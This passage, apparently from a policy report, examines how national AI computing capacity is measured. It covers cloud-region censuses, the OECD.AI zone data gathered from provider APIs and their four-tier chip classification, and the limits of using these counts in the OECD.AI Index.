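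Ownership matters because a cloud provider must obey the laws of both its home country and the country where its machines are. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can demand data that an American company holds in any country. If a country counts as sovereign only when domestic companies run the data centres on its territory, the United States, China and a few European countries qualify.

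According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic suppliers, and American chipmakers account for over 95% of the total. The census did not count individual chips, so this percentage doesn't show how many each company made. A country with a domestic supplier can still depend on foreign ones. In 2023, every chip that the researchers recorded in China's cloud regions came from NVIDIA.

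It would be a mistake to read the two counts as a trend. China's total fell from 27 regions to 22, while the EU's rose from nine to 27, using the sum of the member countries in the 2023 table. (The table's own EU total is 11, but it appears to include Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.) The addition of three European providers accounts for up to six of the EU's new regions. Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100s in 2023 but no cloud accelerators in the later census. Providers may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

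Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, criticise the 2024 census for considering only where computing capacity is located. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operated them. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the figures were 27% and 56%. Domestic companies operated only 10% of all projects, which accounted for 11% of the value.

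Investment is an imperfect substitute for computing capacity, since construction costs differ between countries and some of these data centres may never open. But unlike a count of regions, it gives large projects more weight than small ones, and the difference between 18% and 48% suggests how much that can change the result. The American share could well be even higher, because the researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value.

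## The cloud data and index published on OECD.AI

Researchers originally counted cloud regions by going through cloud providers' websites and order screens. The OECD now collects the cloud data on OECD.AI with programs that query the providers' systems directly. It also counts availability zones, which are smaller units, instead of regions.

The observatory publishes its compute data on a tab of its AI Compute page. The OECD warns in a note that the sources and methods, and therefore the results, may differ from those of its own research. It still publishes such data because it considers timely trends useful to policy makers if the methods are transparent.

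In September 2026, the OECD still described the older count of regions in the overview on the same page. A reader who mistook the number of zones for the number of regions would think a country had more cloud locations than it does.

### How the OECD collects the data

Cloud providers let their customers' software order machines through an application programming interface (API). The OECD sends its queries to the same APIs. Some providers require an account or an access key, but the OECD uses no privileged access or confidential data.

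The OECD retrieves each provider's regions and zones, the "instances" offered in each zone, and the specifications of each instance. An instance is a package of computing that a customer rents as a unit, with a set amount of memory, an ordinary processor and sometimes accelerators. Amazon's p5.48xlarge instance, for example, contains eight H100s. If Amazon's interface lists that instance in a zone, the OECD knows that the zone offers H100s, but not how many such machines Amazon has there.

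Automation makes it practical to repeat the count regularly and to check for many more chip models. The 2023 pilot covered five NVIDIA models, while the current list has about 40 entries, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's MI300X.

| | Region count | Zone data |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Cloud region | Availability zone |
| Collection | Websites and customer order screens | Automated queries to providers' APIs |
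| Providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, OVHcloud, Hetzner, Exoscale | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Exoscale |
| Classes | Training, inference only, neither | Four tiers, plus zones with no GPU |

The list of providers has become shorter. Baidu is new, but Huawei, OVHcloud and Hetzner are missing. The OECD plans to add more providers, such as Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out accelerators. Exoscale is currently the only European provider in the data, and none of these three planned additions is European.

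The data now cover seven cloud providers instead of the original nine, which affects any comparison with the earlier figures. For example, an accelerator that OVHcloud rents out in France is no longer counted, even if it is still running. The OECD's figure of over 70% of world spending on public cloud applies to the original nine providers.

### Four tiers of chip

The OECD sorts chips by whether they can be used for training, fine-tuning and inference. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller set of data, for instance so that it answers questions about one country's tax law. It takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, so older or smaller chips are often enough.

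| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | NVIDIA A100, H100 and B300; AMD MI300X; AWS Trainium2; Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | NVIDIA V100, A30, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | NVIDIA T4; AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI workloads | NVIDIA P4, P100 and M60 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip. A zone with a few H100s and thousands of T4s is in Tier 1, and so is a zone with only H100s. Zones without any of these chips form a fifth category, "no GPU available". The OECD uses "GPU" loosely, since its list also includes other kinds of accelerators.

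The new middle tier changes how some countries are classified, because the OECD now considers the V100 fit for fine-tuning as well as inference. Based on the pilot data alone, Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey would move up a class with no new hardware.

The OECD based the tiers on each chip's documented capabilities and on expert advice, and it gives no numerical threshold. For NVIDIA's chips, memory seems to separate the top two tiers. By the company's specifications, every NVIDIA chip in Tier 1 has at least 40 gigabytes, and none in Tier 2 has more than 32. A chip with more memory can hold more of a model at once. But this rule does not work for other manufacturers. Google's TPU v5 Lite Pod has 16 gigabytes per chip and is in Tier 1, perhaps because Google links these chips together in large groups.

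Tier 1 is therefore very broad. It includes both NVIDIA's B300 and its A40, a 2020 model designed largely for graphics. The B300 can do roughly 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the A40 and has about six times as much memory, yet a zone whose best chip is the A40 has the same rating as a zone with B300s. The A40 is even slightly slower at 16-bit arithmetic than the Tier 2 A30, according to NVIDIA's figures, although it has twice as much memory. A company could train a modest model on A40s but would be very unlikely to choose them for one of the largest.

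At the other end of the scale, "no AI capability" is too strong. The P100 is in Tier 4, but in 2017 Google researchers used eight of them to train the first transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The tiers are better understood as a judgement about what is practical now. As models grow, the OECD will have to move chips to lower tiers, and some countries will drop to a lower tier as a result. The A100, which dates from 2020, is an obvious candidate to be moved.

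The April 2026 version of the list also contains at least one inconsistency, with Google's TPU v3 appearing in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. The best-chip rule therefore doesn't determine the tier of a zone whose best chip is the TPU v3. This probably affects few zones, all of them Google's. Tier 1 may also be too high for Tencent's Zixiao C100, since Tencent introduced Zixiao in 2021 as an inference chip.

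### What the share of zones measures

The OECD's main indicator is the share of a country's zones that fall into each tier:

share of Tier 1 = number of Tier 1 zones in the country ÷ number of all zones in the country

The OECD adds up the zones of all seven providers before dividing. Three invented countries show how the result behaves.

| Country | Tier 1 zones | All zones | Share in Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
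| A | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Country A has twice the share of country B but a tenth of its Tier 1 zones. The share indicates how likely a zone in the country is to offer a chip fit for training, which is useful for understanding a provider's investment policy, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the country has. If providers opened five more zones in country B for ordinary web hosting, B's share would fall to 40% even though the country had lost no accelerators.

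Country C has no zones, so the formula divides zero by zero. This was common in the pilot, where 16 of the 38 OECD members had no cloud region from the six providers. Leaving such countries out of a comparison hides the countries with the least public cloud, but giving them 0% makes them look the same as a country with 20 zones and no chip above Tier 2.

Counting Tier 1 zones avoids these problems, and the OECD's method allows totals by country. But the total depends partly on how providers divide up their sites. Amazon builds each region with at least three zones, while Exoscale treats a single site as a zone. A new Amazon region can therefore add three or more zones to a country's total, while a new Exoscale site adds one, regardless of how much hardware each contains.

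Neither the share nor the total measures the number of chips. Suppose country A's only zone has 50,000 H100s and each of country B's ten Tier 1 zones has 100. A then has 50 times as many H100s as B, but the number of zones puts B ahead by ten to one. The share correctly puts A ahead in this case, but it would still do so if A's zone had only eight H100s.

The OECD also counts how many zones offer a particular chip. A count of 12 for the H100 in a country would mean that customers could rent H100s in 12 zones there, not that the country had 12 of the chips.

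Counting zones provides detail that counting regions could not. If only one of a region's three zones offers H100s, the region count would have recorded the whole region as fit for training, while the zone data show that the other two zones have none. This detail is useful to a hospital or a bank that needs an AI service to keep running. Providers give each zone separate power and cooling so that a failure in one should not stop the others, but if the zone with H100s failed, a customer that relies on them could not switch to another zone in the region.

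### Limits and plans

The OECD states that its data do not show quantities. It also warns that offerings change often and that a periodic snapshot may record the changes late. It advises caution when comparing different versions of the data.

That caution applies even when the providers change nothing. Suppose the OECD adds Huawei, and Huawei has ten zones without accelerators in country B. The country's Tier 1 share falls from 50% to 33% because the OECD has counted another provider. Huawei also makes its own accelerators, the Ascend series, which are not yet on the list. Their effect on China's figures will depend on which tier the OECD puts them in.

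New customers also may not be able to rent a chip that a provider lists. Providers sell out of popular accelerators and often require customers to request a quota before using them. The zone data therefore cannot show how much compute is still available, which the Blueprint had recommended that governments estimate.

The OECD wants to add estimates of energy consumption and data centre capacity to give a better idea of scale. These would complement the zone data well, since the API shows which chips are on offer and electricity limits how many can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a 10-megawatt site could power at most about 14,000 of them, and fewer in practice because cooling and other equipment also need power.

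Even a ceiling would help distinguish a zone of 50,000 accelerators from a zone of 100. But the OECD would still need to match electricity figures to zones, and the providers know their own consumption best. An earlier version of the observatory's compute page, which the OECD kept online until at least June 2026, described the expert group as working with major AI computing companies to gather data on energy use. Progress in measuring scale may depend on how much those companies are willing to publish.

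### Compute in the OECD.AI Index

The OECD published the cloud data separately and also planned to use them in a broader measure of national AI policy. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their region count would contribute data to a forthcoming index. The OECD published the index's technical paper, *The OECD.AI Index*, on 19 February 2026.

Computing capacity is only a small part of the subject. The Index is meant to help governments assess how far they have implemented the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019 and which member countries updated in May 2024. It has five components, one for each of the policy recommendations that the OECD makes to governments:

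1. Investing in AI research and development.
2. Fostering an inclusive environment that enables AI.
3. Shaping rules and policies that work across borders.
4. Building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market.
5. International co-operation for trustworthy AI.

Compute fits most naturally under the second, because the Recommendation includes computing infrastructure in the "ecosystem" that governments should foster. The components are divided into sub-components, each with one or more indicators, for a total of 28 indicators (OECD, 2026).

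Compute was nevertheless one of the original reasons for building the Index. *AI Index*, the OECD's page for the expert group behind it, lists AI compute among the essentials "not currently captured elsewhere". This was no longer quite true by the time the Index appeared, because the Tony Blair Institute had published two editions of its own comparison. The OECD had hoped to have the Index ready for its 2024 review of the AI Principles, but published it 21 months after updating them.

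The group wanted to cover as many countries as possible, but so far the Index covers only OECD members. This may be an acceptable start for research policy or labour law, but for compute it leaves out China, which was second only to the United States in the last region census, as well as India, Singapore and Brazil. According to the OECD's *AI Index* website, future editions should extend to other countries that adhere to the Recommendation and to members of the Global Partnership on AI, but China belongs to neither group.

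In a 2026 summary of the technical paper, Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts reports that the OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between components. The two region censuses are from the same years, so the compute data in the first edition probably come from counts of regions and may not match the zone data on the observatory's compute page.

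To combine 28 indicators into one index, the OECD harmonises the data, estimates missing values, puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Each of these steps can change what a compute figure means.

Filling in missing values is risky for a country with no cloud zones. Its share of Tier 1 zones is undefined, but its number of Tier 1 zones is zero. An estimate based on similar countries would count machines that the country does not have.

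The choice of indicator can matter more than the scaling. One common scaling method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 1 and the others a proportional score in between. Suppose an index applied this method to the three invented countries and gave country C a zero. If it used the share of Tier 1 zones, A would score 1 and B would score 0.5. If it used the number of Tier 1 zones from the same data, B would score 1 and A would score 0.1.

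How much any of this affects the total depends on the weights. If all 28 indicators counted equally, each would account for about 3.6% of a country's score. A country could then go from the bottom of the compute scale to the top and gain fewer than four points out of 100, and it could make up for having no accelerators by doing well on a few other indicators. This need not be a fault in an index of policy, since a government can follow the OECD's recommendations conscientiously and still have no large data centre on its territory, but it makes a high total weak evidence of computing capacity.

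According to the Ukrainian summary, the technical paper also includes robustness and sensitivity tests. Such tests usually vary choices like the weights to see whether countries' scores change much. They can show that a result does not depend on one arbitrary decision, but they can't fill gaps in the original data.

The OECD does not intend the Index as a ranking or as a measure of overall readiness for AI. It updates the Index every year and asks readers to interpret year-to-year changes with care, because the indicators and data may also change. The website has a profile of each country and links from each component to most of the underlying data. Officials who want to know about compute will learn more from that data than from a component score, which combines compute with other things.
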